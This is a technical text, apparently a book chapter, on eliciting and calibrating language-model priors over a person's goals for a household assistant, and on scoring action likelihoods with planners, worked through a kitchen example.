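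When log-probabilities are unavailable, the assistant can also ask many times for the single most likely goal and use each goal's share of the answers as its probability. With 100 answers, the standard error on a goal whose true share is 0.15 is about 0.04. Rare goals often disappear from small samples. Shen and colleagues note that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five answers at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's distribution before each token is drawn, and values below 1 sharpen it. If a single alternative holds the other 90%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the 10% to about 4%, which accounts for the 81%. At a temperature of 1, the chance of missing the option would be 59%. At 0.2, a one-token answer with a true probability of 0.70 in the kitchen example would come up 99.9% of the time, so counts taken at low temperature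 are a poor estimate of the underlying distribution.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, ran the most direct comparison of counting a model's sampled answers and asking it to state probabilities. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, where a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly, with 300 airports to choose from. At a temperature of 0.2, all 300 single answers were Chicago O'Hare. At a temperature of 1, 97% were O'Hare and 3% Chicago Midway, an entropy of 0.18 bits. When asked about 20 times for a full distribution, the model named 34 or 35 airports in total, with an entropy of around 4 bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two methods, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, was 0.64 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.61 at a temperature of 1.

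Sampling temperature can explain the collapse at 0.2 but not at 1. Huang and colleagues think that asking for one destination elicits the model's best single guess, while asking for a distribution elicits its beliefs about all the options. The counts are wrong, since people in Indianapolis do not all fly to Chicago. The stated numbers may be wrong too, because the study measured how reproducible they are but did not check them against real travel.

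Their other findings suggest that the choice of model matters more than the details of the prompt. Given the same airports, Llama models of different sizes produced distributions that diverged by 0.36 to 0.50, on a version of the scale with a maximum of 0.69. Changing the traveller's age, education or location within one model shifted the distribution by 0.13 to 0.33. A developer who upgrades an assistant's language model may therefore change its goal prior unintentionally.

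### Comparing goals in pairs

The assistant can query the language model for the ratio of two goals' probabilities instead of a whole distribution. Three ratios would determine the kitchen prior: pasta is 4.67 times as likely as tea, tea is 1.5 times as likely as setting the table, and setting the table is twice as likely as feeding the cat. The other three pairs can be used to check these ratios. Pasta should be 7 times as likely as setting the table, and if the model outputs 3, no prior fits all its answers. A programmer can then fit the closest prior, for example with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each goal a strength s and sets the probability of choosing goal i over goal j to sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ).

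Fitting a strength to each goal from pairwise comparisons requires either the model's odds for each pair or answers that vary across repeated requests. If the model picks pasta over tea every time, its answers give only a ranking. The order in which the two goals are presented can also affect the answer, so a careful assistant asks about each pair in both orders.

The case for pairwise comparisons comes mainly from research on people. Jhang recounts that BIRD's developers, who were building a system for probabilistic inference with language models, found it hard to get people to agree on numerical probabilities and collected pairwise preferences instead. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested whether language models also give better priors through pairwise comparisons.

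### Iterated in-context learning

In the procedures so far, researchers ask the model for its prior directly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, infer it from how a model responds to evidence, using a method psychologists developed for people. In one task, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, their program drew a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again about a man of that age. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each, at a temperature of 1, and took the last predictions as samples from the model's prior over lifespans.

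The method relies on a property of Bayes' rule. Suppose we draw a hypothesis from the prior and generate data from the likelihood under that hypothesis, and a reasoner then draws a new hypothesis from the posterior given those data. Averaged over the data, the new hypothesis also follows the prior. Each round therefore preserves the prior distribution over hypotheses, and long chains of rounds normally converge to it from any starting point.

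For goals, the data would be actions. The assistant would describe an action to the language model, take the goal it returns, use a planner to sample an action that someone with that goal would take, and repeat. This requires an action likelihood before the prior can be estimated, and the result is reliable only if the action likelihoods implicit in the language model's answers match the planner's.

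Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's distributions peaked in the same places as people's for six everyday quantities, including film running times and cake baking times. They compared the distributions by eye because the human data existed only as published figures. They also used the recovered priors to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about cause and effect, but this improved only a little on using a uniform prior. Where one factor made an effect more likely, predictions from the recovered prior correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86, against 0.85 for the uniform prior. Where the factor prevented the effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior's average error was slightly larger.

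A more serious problem is that the argument requires the model to draw its answers from a posterior, and it may not. In another of Zhu and Griffiths's tasks, the model sees the results of ten coin flips and predicts the number of heads in the next hundred, which then sets the odds for ten new flips. GPT-4's chains ended mostly at all heads or all tails, which would be an odd prior for coins. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) points out that a model with no prior, one that repeats the proportion it has just seen, would produce the same pattern. Its chains drift until they reach ten heads or ten tails, then stay there. If they start from three heads in ten, 30% of them end at all heads.

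The remedy is to start chains from different values and check whether they end in the same place. GPT-4o mini failed this test on coins: its chains' end points followed their starting values, as the simple calculation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed, and none of their distributions piled up at both extremes. Every model passed on lifespans. However, passing does not prove that a model samples. GPT-4o's coin chains always ended near all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, and Cui and Yu do not accept this as a belief about coins.

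The same failure would affect goals in the kitchen example. Suppose the model always outputs the most probable goal. After the kettle it outputs pasta, whose posterior is 0.62. It also outputs pasta after the planner's other actions for that goal, such as taking out a pan, so a chain that reaches pasta stays there. The procedure then estimates the prior on pasta as 1.00, while the model's actual prior is 0.70.

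*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) extends the idea by using a language model to resample the variables of a structured problem over many rounds. It notes that this takes more computation than generating an answer once, and it mentions language-model priors inside probabilistic programs as future work. The next table gives rough estimates of the computation each procedure needs. An assistant has to repeat that computation whenever the context changes, for example when the time changes from seven to nine.

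| Procedure | Model calls for 4 goals | Model calls for 20 goals | Needs log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing log-probabilities, one wording each | 4 | 20 | Yes |
| Option letters, every rotation | 4 | 20 | Yes |
| Stated numbers, averaged over three answers | 3 | 3 | No |
| Counting 100 answers | 100 | 100 | No |
| Pairs, each asked both ways | 12 | 380 | No |
| Iterated learning, 100 chains of 12 rounds | 1,200 | 1,200 | No |

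### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to give answers that people rate as helpful, which tends to concentrate probability on the one answer that looks best. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that distributions taken from option log-probabilities are usually much sharper than real distributions of human opinion. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) finds that most models' token probabilities are too polarised, whether or not the favoured answer is correct.

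This is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose older base models, curie and davinci-002, for their CLIPS assistant, citing their "more diffuse probabilities". CLIPS uses these models only to score instructions, but the same reason applies to priors. In the kitchen example, two actions like filling the kettle make tea more probable than pasta. If an instruction-tuned model gave pasta a prior of 0.97 and tea 0.01, it would take five such actions.

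Base models do not always do better than instruction-tuned ones, though. On SimBench, a model scores 100 if it reproduces the distribution of human answers exactly and 0 if it does no better than assigning every option equal probability. Hu and colleagues read letter probabilities from base models and asked instruction-tuned models for stated numbers. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, and its instruction-tuned counterpart scored 19.8. For Qwen2.5-72B, the scores were 13.3 and 27.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8. Among small models, the base version can score higher, and the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B scored −21.4. These comparisons change both the model and the elicitation procedure, so they show which combination works better but not how much of the gain comes from each.

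Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to two effects of instruction tuning. It helps by making models better at following the question's instructions, but hurts by reducing the entropy of their answers. The net effect was positive on questions where people mostly agree and negative where they differ. Goals at the start of an evening resemble the questions where people differ, since the person could want several things. Ten of the 45 models scored below 0, so a uniform distribution would have been closer to people's answers than those models were. The benchmark covers survey responses and laboratory choices, so its ranking of models may not hold for household goals.

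### Which models still return log-probabilities

The two procedures that read token probabilities need a model that exposes them. Researchers can read the probability of every token in an open-weight model such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma. Providers of closed models choose what to return, and according to Huang and colleagues, most return only the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. A goal whose letter is not among those tokens gets no probability, and a whole sentence cannot be scored if any of its tokens is missing. For the 300 airports in their study, full scoring would also have taken 300 to 900 passes per distribution.

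Some recent closed models return log-probabilities. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) obtained them from GPT-5.2 for 30 difficult science questions and compared them with the model's stated probabilities. A coefficient fitted to describe how the model transforms probabilities was about 1.06 using the stated probabilities and 0.80 using the log-probabilities, so the two sources are related but not interchangeable. There is less published evidence for newer models. Jhang's main experiments, which include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, use only stated probabilities, so they don't show whether those models' interfaces return log-probabilities. An open-weight model is the safest choice for a long-lived product that needs token probabilities, while developers who need the strongest closed models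 will probably have to work with stated probabilities.

### Keeping the evidence out of the prompt

Whatever the procedure, the prompt has to leave out the behaviour that the planner will score. Otherwise the calculation counts that behaviour twice, as in the earlier example of suggestions based on the kettle. Write c for the context, such as the hour and the room, and a for the person's action. Even if the model weighed the action correctly, the result would be proportional to

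P(a|g,c)² P(g|c)

instead of P(a|g,c) P(g|c). The error grows as the person acts. Suppose the person takes two actions that each favour tea over pasta by 2.67 to 1. Between these two goals, the correct probability of tea is then 0.60. If the prompt describes both actions and the planner scores them as well, the result is 0.92. An assistant that asks before fetching anything when it is less than 90% sure would ask in the first case and fetch the tea in the second.

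A simple rule is to include in the prompt only what was settled before the first action the planner scores. The prompt can give the time, the day, the room, the objects that were there when the person came in, and known habits, such as having pasta on most Tuesdays. The rule excludes the action itself and its traces, such as a full kettle, an open drawer, or the person standing at the sink. If the system scores utterances separately, the rule also excludes anything the person has said.

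Evidence about the person's actions can enter a prompt unnoticed. A camera system that lists "objects in the scene" may list those nearest the person's hand, which they have just reached for. A log of habits may include the current evening. Entering the kitchen at seven is also an action, so it belongs in the prompt only if the planner starts scoring actions after that point.

The prompt can include earlier actions as long as the planner does not also score them. For example, if the prompt includes the person filling the kettle, the model's answer can serve as the prior over goals, and the planner scores only later actions. But the assistant then relies on the language model's estimate of how strongly filling a kettle suggests making tea.

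Sometimes a programmer cannot remove the evidence from a prompt but knows how strong it is. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, provide a method for this case, which they developed to measure social stereotypes. They work in log-odds, where Bayes' rule becomes addition. For prompt i, they treat the observed log-odds yᵢ between two answers as the sum of a prior u common to all the prompts, an offset δᵢ for the evidence in that prompt, and random noise. With m prompts, the best estimate of the prior is

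u = Σ (yᵢ − δᵢ) / (m + σ²τ)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ sets how strongly the method pulls uncertain estimates towards equal probabilities.

In the kitchen example, suppose the model has read about the kettle and gives tea 0.36 and pasta 0.62, or log-odds of −0.56 for tea. The planner's ratio of 2.67 adds 0.98 to the log-odds. Ignoring noise, subtracting this leaves −1.54, which corresponds to the original 0.15 for tea and 0.70 for pasta. The subtraction is exact only if the model gave the kettle the same weight as the planner does. If the model treated the kettle as four-to-one evidence for tea, the estimated prior would be too favorable to tea.

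Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a task where the offset is zero by design. They gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which of 26 alphabet shifts had produced them. Random strings favour no shift, but all three models clearly preferred some shifts, each in a different pattern. A language model may therefore favour some options without any reason in the prompt or general knowledge. A programmer can detect this by giving the model the same list of goals with a context unrelated to them and measuring how far its probabilities are from uniform.

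Asking for the prior and the posterior in separate calls, as Jhang does, shows how much the evidence changed the model's answer, but the stated prior may not be the one behind the posterior. *AutoElicit* (2024) proposes testing this by inferring the prior implied by a model's predictions and comparing it with the prior the model gives when prompted. If the two differ, an assistant that multiplies the stated prior by a planner's likelihood can infer a different goal from the one the model would give after reading the whole story, even when the model and the planner assign the same likelihoods to the evidence.

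## Checking whether the goal prior is calibrated, and correcting it

The four probabilities a language model returns can sum to one and still be badly wrong about the person. Checking them requires comparing them with what people in that setting do.

### What a correct prior would be

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of numerical estimation for language models, calls a model well calibrated if events it gives probability p happen with long-run frequency p. For a goal prior, this means that across the occasions when the assistant gives some goal 0.70, the person pursues that goal about 70% of the time. The correct probability for a goal is therefore how often people in this setting pursue it, so a single evening cannot show that 0.70 was wrong.

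The prompt defines the setting. If it mentions only a kitchen at 7 pm, the relevant frequency covers all kitchens at that hour. If it adds that today is Tuesday and two children are at home, the frequency covers only kitchens at 7 pm on Tuesdays in homes with two children present, and far fewer records exist to estimate it from.

A prior can be calibrated on average but wrong for every household. If half of all households always make tea at seven and the other half always cook pasta, a prior of 0.50 for each goal is perfectly calibrated across households, but within each household the true frequency is 1 for one goal and 0 for the other.

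### Three scores

Suppose the assistant uses the kitchen prior on 100 evenings. The person cooks pasta on 50 of them, makes tea on 25, sets the table on 15 and feeds the cat on 10.

The log score for an evening is −log₂ P(g) bits, where g is the person's true goal. Lower is better. The Brier score is the sum over all goals of (P(gᵢ) − xᵢ)², where xᵢ is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. When the person cooks pasta, the Brier score is 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.125.

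| Goal pursued | Evenings | Prior | Log score | Gain over uniform | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook pasta | 50 | 0.70 | 0.51 | +1.49 | 0.125 |
| Make tea | 25 | 0.15 | 2.74 | −0.74 | 1.225 |
| Set the table | 15 | 0.10 | 3.32 | −1.32 | 1.325 |
| Feed the cat | 10 | 0.05 | 4.32 | −2.32 | 1.425 |
| Average | | | 1.87 | +0.13 | 0.71 |

A uniform prior gets a log score of 2 bits and a Brier score of 0.75 every evening, so the kitchen prior does slightly better on both. Both scores are proper, meaning that a prior equal to the true frequencies gets the best long-run average. They differ mainly in how they treat extreme errors. A prior that gives the true goal a probability of zero gets an infinite log score, while the Brier score never exceeds 2. The log score suits inverse planning better, because no evidence can raise the probability of a goal whose prior is zero.

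*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) is one of the few goal-inference studies to report a Brier score. It gives the score for a model and for human participants at several points in each test scene, including the start. The score at the start measures only the prior, because no one has acted yet.

Expected calibration error measures the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A researcher groups all predictions by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between that probability and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. In the example, the gaps are 0.20 for pasta, 0.10 for tea and 0.05 each for the table and the cat, so the average is 0.10.

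Calibration error can be low even when the prior is useless. A uniform prior over four goals makes 400 predictions of 0.25 over 100 evenings. Exactly 100 of them come true, whatever the person does, so the error is always zero. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence of a useful prior unless the log score is also good.

### Bits gained over a uniform prior

The fifth column of the table shows how much the prior helped on each evening, as the log score of a uniform prior minus that of the kitchen prior. For n candidate goals and true frequencies f, the long-run average gain is

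log₂ n − H(f) − D(f‖P)

H(f) is the entropy of the true frequencies, and D(f‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of f(g) log₂(f(g)/P(g)) over the goals. The divergence is zero when the prior equals the true frequencies and grows as the prior moves away from them. In the example, the gain is 2 − 1.74 − 0.13 = 0.13 bits. Even a perfect prior would gain only 0.26 bits, because this person's evenings are hard to predict.

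The gain is negative when the divergence exceeds the maximum possible gain. If a person feeds the cat on 70% of evenings and cooks pasta on 5%, with tea and the table at their prior probabilities, the kitchen prior gains 2 − 1.32 − 2.47 = −1.79 bits. An assistant in that household would do much better with a uniform prior.

Gains over a uniform prior are comparable only when the list of goals is the same. If a programmer expands a list of four goals with four more that nobody pursues, the uniform prior's score worsens from 2 bits to 3. The gain of a prior that gives the new goals almost no probability then rises by nearly one bit, although that prior predicts the observed goals no better than before.

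### Why researchers rarely run the check

Most research on goal inference has no data on actual goal frequencies to compare a prior with. Ying and colleagues note that probabilistic social judgements lack a ground-truth answer, so they score their system by how closely its ratings correlate with people's. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) comes closer to checking the prior itself. It compares a uniform prior, a prior based on how easy each goal is, and an empirical prior from data on people solving the problems. The last two performed about equally well, and the choice of prior mattered less than the choice of likelihood. But this study also measured performance by agreement with human judgements, so an assistant could score well by sharing people's mistaken beliefs about how often each goal occurs.

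Benchmarks with known goals can also be poor tests of calibration. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) asked four models to score every candidate goal, with scores summing to one, which is the output a calibration check needs. But they counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those tied for the highest score, so a model could get the same credit for giving the true goal 0.30 as for giving it 0.95. A log score would not have helped much, because the goals came from a collection of planning problems and their frequencies reflect how the designers built it.

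The cooking simulations of Ghose and colleagues weighted every combination of preferences equally, but real people cook some recipes far more often than others. With an open list of goals, the first guess from the best version of their system was right in 78.9% of cases. We can't tell from that figure whether goals it gave a probability of 0.70 were right 70% of the time.

Even with good records, the check needs many evenings. In the example, the gain on a single evening ranges from −2.32 to +1.49 bits, with a standard deviation of 1.42. After 100 evenings, the standard error of the average is 0.14, larger than the average gain of 0.13. The average gain would be two standard errors above zero after about 500 evenings. Pooling records from many households reaches that number sooner, but it tests the prior against the average household.

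### Records of what people do at seven

Time-use surveys are the most promising source of real frequencies. *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses* (2026) describes the largest American one, the American Time Use Survey, which the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics has run since 2003. Each respondent recalls every activity from one day, 4 am to 4 am, with its duration, location and whether others were present. *Hierarchical Semi-Markov Models with Duration-Aware Dynamics for Activity Sequences* (2025) uses these diaries at ten-minute resolution and keeps activities such as cooking, laundry and leisure separate.

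A researcher could select the people in a diary survey who were at home at 7 pm, count what they did next, and score a language model given only the hour and the place. The count has to use the survey's weights, because interviewers split their work evenly between weekdays and weekends, although weekends are only two days in seven. If people cooked at seven on 40% of weekdays and 60% of weekend days, an unweighted count would give 50% instead of the correct 46%. Energy researchers who use such diaries have often left the weights out.

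Diaries, though, record broad activities rather than goals. A category like cooking does not separate pasta from soup, and the diary of someone who went to make tea and ended up on the phone may show only the phone call. Home sensors can record that the kettle was used, but someone still has to label what the person wanted. *AutoElicit*, for example, uses ten daily measures of activity and physiology from the homes of 78 people living with dementia, but the labels in that dataset mark urinary tract infections, not goals.

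No published study appears to have scored a language model's goal prior against either kind of record. The nearest comparisons use simulated days. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (Xia, Kuang and Hu, 2026) simulated an ordinary summer weekday in Philadelphia with language-model agents and compared the share of agents doing each activity at each hour with survey data. Agents without data on people's routines matched the survey poorly, with an average correlation of 0.528. Those simulating employed adults spent much of the day on sleep and other biological needs and almost no time working.

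Agents that received demographic profiles and typical routines from the American Time Use Survey reached a correlation of 0.912. This is partly circular, because the comparison data came from the same survey. A better test used a separate household survey from a heatwave in July 2024, which the agents had not seen. There the correlation was 0.349 for agents without the time-use data and 0.836 for agents with it. The weak result without the data may be due more to the simulation than to the language model, since the baseline agents chose activities by a generic scheme of needs. Still, a developer who can put real routines into the prompt has good reason to do so.

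In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five language models how people with given characteristics would divide a day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. They fitted the same model of time allocation to the answers and to the diaries of 4,307 survey respondents, then compared the fitted weights. Claude 3.7 came closest to the human weights, with an average deviation of 0.094, and Qwen 2.5 was furthest at 0.189.

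The errors were concentrated in particular groups. Among respondents, being Black was associated with more time on all three named activities relative to the "everything else" category. Most of the models underestimated this association and often reversed it. They also misjudged people living with a spouse. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and whole-day totals differ greatly from a choice between tea and pasta. But the pattern matters for goal priors, because an assistant can be well calibrated over a population and consistently wrong in some people's homes.

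Results from travel research are also mixed. In *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3 wrote travel diaries from census and land-use data. It did better on some measures than statistical models fitted to a household travel survey, and worse on others.

### Evidence from priors for statistical models

More direct evidence on elicited priors comes from statistics, where researchers ask language models for priors over regression coefficients. A coefficient describes how strongly one measurement, such as a patient's age, affects the prediction.

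For each coefficient, *AutoElicit* asks a model for a best guess and a standard deviation. It does this with 100 rephrased descriptions of the task and combines the answers into one prior, a weighted mixture of 100 bell curves. The researchers compared this with an uninformative prior centred on zero, using three models, one artificial dataset and five clinical ones. The elicited priors usually gave better predictions from few examples. The infection data were private and so absent from the models' training. On these data, the elicited priors matched the uninformative prior's peak accuracy after about 15 labelled examples, 220 days earlier in the study. The artificial dataset is weak evidence, because its description included the equation.

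Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help*, argue that such comparisons are too easy. They tested priors from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite against the best conventional alternatives, which are centred on zero and mostly fit their strength to the data. The elicited priors clearly helped on one of four main benchmarks, a set of New York house sales from May and June 2026 that neither model could have memorised. They reduced prediction error there by 5.8% with 20 training examples, but had no advantage with 100. The gains were marginal on two other benchmarks, and on the fourth the elicited prior increased the average error.

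They then chose 18 further problems by a rule fixed in advance, using only the smaller Gemini model. With 20 examples, the elicited prior was better on six, by 1.7 to 7.4%, and about as good on eight. It was worse on four, by 8.8 to 57%, and two of those were synthetic datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated.

The same study found that errors in the models' answers correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated requests, paraphrases and the two companies' models, and that averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Averaging over rotated option letters, as described earlier, can remove an effect of position, but not an error that every answer shares. Treating the answers as independent makes the shared error larger. If three models each put pasta at 4.67 times the probability of tea and the assistant multiplies their priors, pasta becomes 102 times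 as probable, although the models probably learned from much the same text.

Models' uncertainty estimates are also unreliable. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Each answer included a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time, and more reasoning effort brought no consistent improvement. On the American health questions that asked for a proportion, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. This error matters for a goal prior because the probability that someone is cooking pasta at seven is also an estimate of how common something is.

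Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. They set aside 30% of the answers and measured each error relative to the stated width of its interval. They then rescaled the remaining intervals by the factor that would have made about 95% of the set-aside intervals contain the true value. This method needs known answers for the 30% set aside, which a developer would have to collect for household goals.

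Renda and colleagues tested language models' priors on 178 statistics about health, jobs and company finance. The priors were about as informative as five samples from the population, and the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. The priors were more useful when combined with data. For OpenAI's o4-mini, starting from the model's prior instead of an uninformative one gave a better estimate in 50 to 82% of cases, depending on the subject and the number of samples.

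### Flattening the prior

If the probabilities are too extreme, an assistant can temper them by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling, where T is a temperature like the one used in sampling. With T = 2, the kitchen prior of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 becomes 0.47, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.13. Alternatively, the assistant can mix 90% of the prior with 10% of a uniform one, which gives 0.655, 0.160, 0.115 and 0.070. The next table shows the average gain over a uniform prior, in bits, for three invented households.

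| True frequencies (pasta, tea, table, cat) | Kitchen prior | Tempered, T = 2 | Mixed with 10% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | +0.68 | +0.52 | +0.67 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | +0.13 | +0.25 | +0.18 |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.10, 0.70 | −1.79 | −0.72 | −1.42 |

Tempering worsens predictions a fair amount when the prior was right and improves them considerably when it was overconfident. With records from a few hundred evenings, a developer can choose the T with the best average log score. For the second household the best T is about 1.7, but T = 2 scores almost as well, so a rough value is good enough. No temperature above zero changes the order of the goals, so the cat is still the lowest-ranked goal for the third household.

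Mixing is the safer correction because every goal keeps at least 90% of its probability, so the log score on any evening is at most 0.15 bits worse than before. Mixing gives every goal a probability of at least 0.025. Tempering leaves a probability of zero at zero, so a prior that may contain zeros needs mixing first. The two corrections also have different effects on how quickly the person's actions can overturn the prior, which a later section covers.

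The uniform share can vary with the data. Zou and Liu tried a rule that either used the elicited prior in full or discarded it, depending on how well it agreed with the data. The rule kept some harmful priors, and its worst-case error was 13.9% above that of the best available prior. A mixture that reweighted its components by how well each predicted the data stayed within 7.5% of the best available prior's error on every external test.

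The same idea works for goals. The assistant starts with a weight of 0.9 on the language model's prior and 0.1 on the uniform prior. After each evening, it multiplies each weight by the probability its prior gave to the goal the person pursued, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the person feeds the cat two evenings in a row, the language model's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.64 and then to 0.26. But this mixture can only move the language model's prior towards uniform, so it will never predict that the person is about to feed the cat.

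### Counting the person's own evenings

To learn what one person does, the assistant can treat the prior as a number of imaginary evenings, called pseudo-counts. If the language model's prior is worth k evenings, the assistant starts with k × P(g) evenings for each goal and adds the ones it observes. After N evenings, of which the person spent c(g) on goal g, the new prior is

P′(g) = (k P(g) + c(g)) / (k + N)

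Statisticians call this updating a Dirichlet prior. Suppose that in ten evenings the person made tea six times, cooked pasta three times, set the table once and never fed the cat.

| Goal | Language model's prior | Observed evenings | New prior, k = 5 | New prior, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook pasta | 0.70 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Make tea | 0.15 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Set the table | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
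| Feed the cat | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

After ten evenings, tea is the most probable goal with k = 5, but pasta is still far ahead with k = 50. With k = 0, which uses the counts alone, feeding the cat would have a probability of zero after those ten evenings. In the household that mostly feeds the cat, that goal overtakes pasta after about k evenings.

Renda and colleagues' result of about five samples is a reasonable first guess for k, although it comes from averages and proportions in large datasets. A developer with records from many households can do better by trying several values of k, predicting each evening from the same household's earlier evenings, and keeping the value with the best log score. A large k will score best if most households resemble the language model's prior, and a small k if they differ widely.

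The counts must come from goals the assistant has confirmed, for instance when the person sat down with a cup of tea or said what they were making. If the assistant counts its own guesses, an early bias towards pasta makes it guess pasta more often, and those guesses then enter the counts as evidence. The prompt should also leave out any habits that the counts already cover, because otherwise the same evenings are counted twice.

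Each setting needs its own counts, because ten observations at seven in the evening are weak evidence about a person's goals at noon on Sunday. A new setting therefore starts from the language model's prior, weighted as k imaginary observations.

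## Scoring how well each goal explains the observed actions

Bayes' rule requires the action likelihood P(a|g) as well as a goal prior. An assistant can calculate the likelihood with a planner or ask a language model for it. A language model can also write the description of the kitchen that the planner uses.

### Likelihoods from a planner

A planner needs a formal description of the objects in the kitchen, the actions a person can take, and what each action requires and changes. Researchers usually write this description in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses such a description and the Boltzmann rule to score goals.

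The result depends on how the programmer measures cost. Suppose someone who wants tea can either fill the kettle first or take out a cup first. If cost is measured in steps, both orders have the same cost, and the Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of 0.5. If cost is measured in seconds, filling the kettle first is faster because the water heats while the person fetches the cup. If this saves 20 seconds and β is 0.07 per second, the probability of filling the kettle first is 0.80, as in the earlier example. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only with its unit of cost. The planner also doesn't model habits, so someone who always takes out the cup first looks inefficient.

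A goal can also have several good plans. Some people boil pasta water in a kettle and others heat it in the pan. If filling the kettle has a probability of 0.55 for the first group and 0.05 for the second, and the groups are equally large, the likelihood of filling the kettle given the pasta goal is 0.30. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) averages over a set of policies for each goal in this way, with equal weights. An observer should update the weights after each action. If a pasta cook fills the kettle, the probability that they belong to the first group rises from 0.50 to 0.92. If that group switches the kettle on next with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, the likelihood of this second action is 0.83, compared with 0.50 if the weights stayed equal.

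In physical manipulation, the planner has far more to compute. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) infers what a person wants a robot to do from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes goals as short programs, and a planner scores them, which requires working out what the person could have done instead. The system uses one β for the choice of strategy and another for how smoothly the person carries it out. Exact likelihoods would take too long to compute, so the system approximates them from many simulated movements on graphics processors. After one demonstration, the robot's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than when planning with a vision-language model alone, and after three it was 28 points higher. These gains come from the whole system, so they do not show how much the likelihood contributed.

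### People who plan only a few steps ahead

The Boltzmann rule describes a person who knows how good every option is but sometimes picks a worse one at random. Real people often make mistakes differently, by following a poor plan for a while before they notice the problem and turn back.

In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced sequential inverse plan search (SIPS), which open-ended SIPS builds on. They assume that a person searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget runs out, follows the partial plan to its end, and then searches again. The search is also slightly random. The observer simulates many such people, each with a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those whose plans match the observed actions.

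The program corrects early mistakes in two further ways. When the simulated people become too alike, it tries replacing some of their goals with others close to the current situation. It also replans from around the point where a simulated person's actions stopped matching the real ones. Each change must pass a statistical acceptance test, so that the way the program suggests changes does not act as a hidden prior.

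The main test was a maze in which a player collects keys, opens doors and tries to reach one of three gems. Each key works only once, so a careless player can make a gem unreachable. Ramírez and Geffner's likelihood assumes the goal remains achievable, so it cannot account for such failures. SIPS can, because it models the player as planning with a limited search budget, and a player with a small budget might well use the only key on the nearest door.

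In a pilot study, eight people rated how likely each goal was for ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and at 0.51 with a Boltzmann model. When one player backtracked to fetch a second key, people's ratings and SIPS's inferences shifted to another gem. The Boltzmann model still favored the first gem, because under that model undoing an earlier move is a fairly ordinary mistake. The sample is small, but the difference is large and has a clear cause.

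SIPS also needed less computation in three of the four domains tested. In the gem maze, it took 3.3 seconds to start and an average of 0.86 seconds per observed step. The Boltzmann model, which computes a full policy for every goal in advance, took 55 minutes to start and still guessed at chance level. Three quarters of the way through a path, a version of that model given the paths in advance picked the right gem 80% of the time, against 74% for SIPS.

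In a server-attack domain with 20 goals, SIPS was right 87% of the time at the same point and took 28 seconds per step. This is too slow for a kitchen assistant, although faster hardware would help. On paths from five real players, its accuracy was 79% in the gem maze and 73% in the block-stacking game.

### Inferring how reliable the person is

Programmers usually fix β in advance. An assistant can instead infer it together with the goal:

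P(g, β | a₁…aₙ) ∝ P(g) P(β) Π P(aₜ | g, β)

The product runs over the observed actions. Adding up the results for all values of β gives the posterior over goals.

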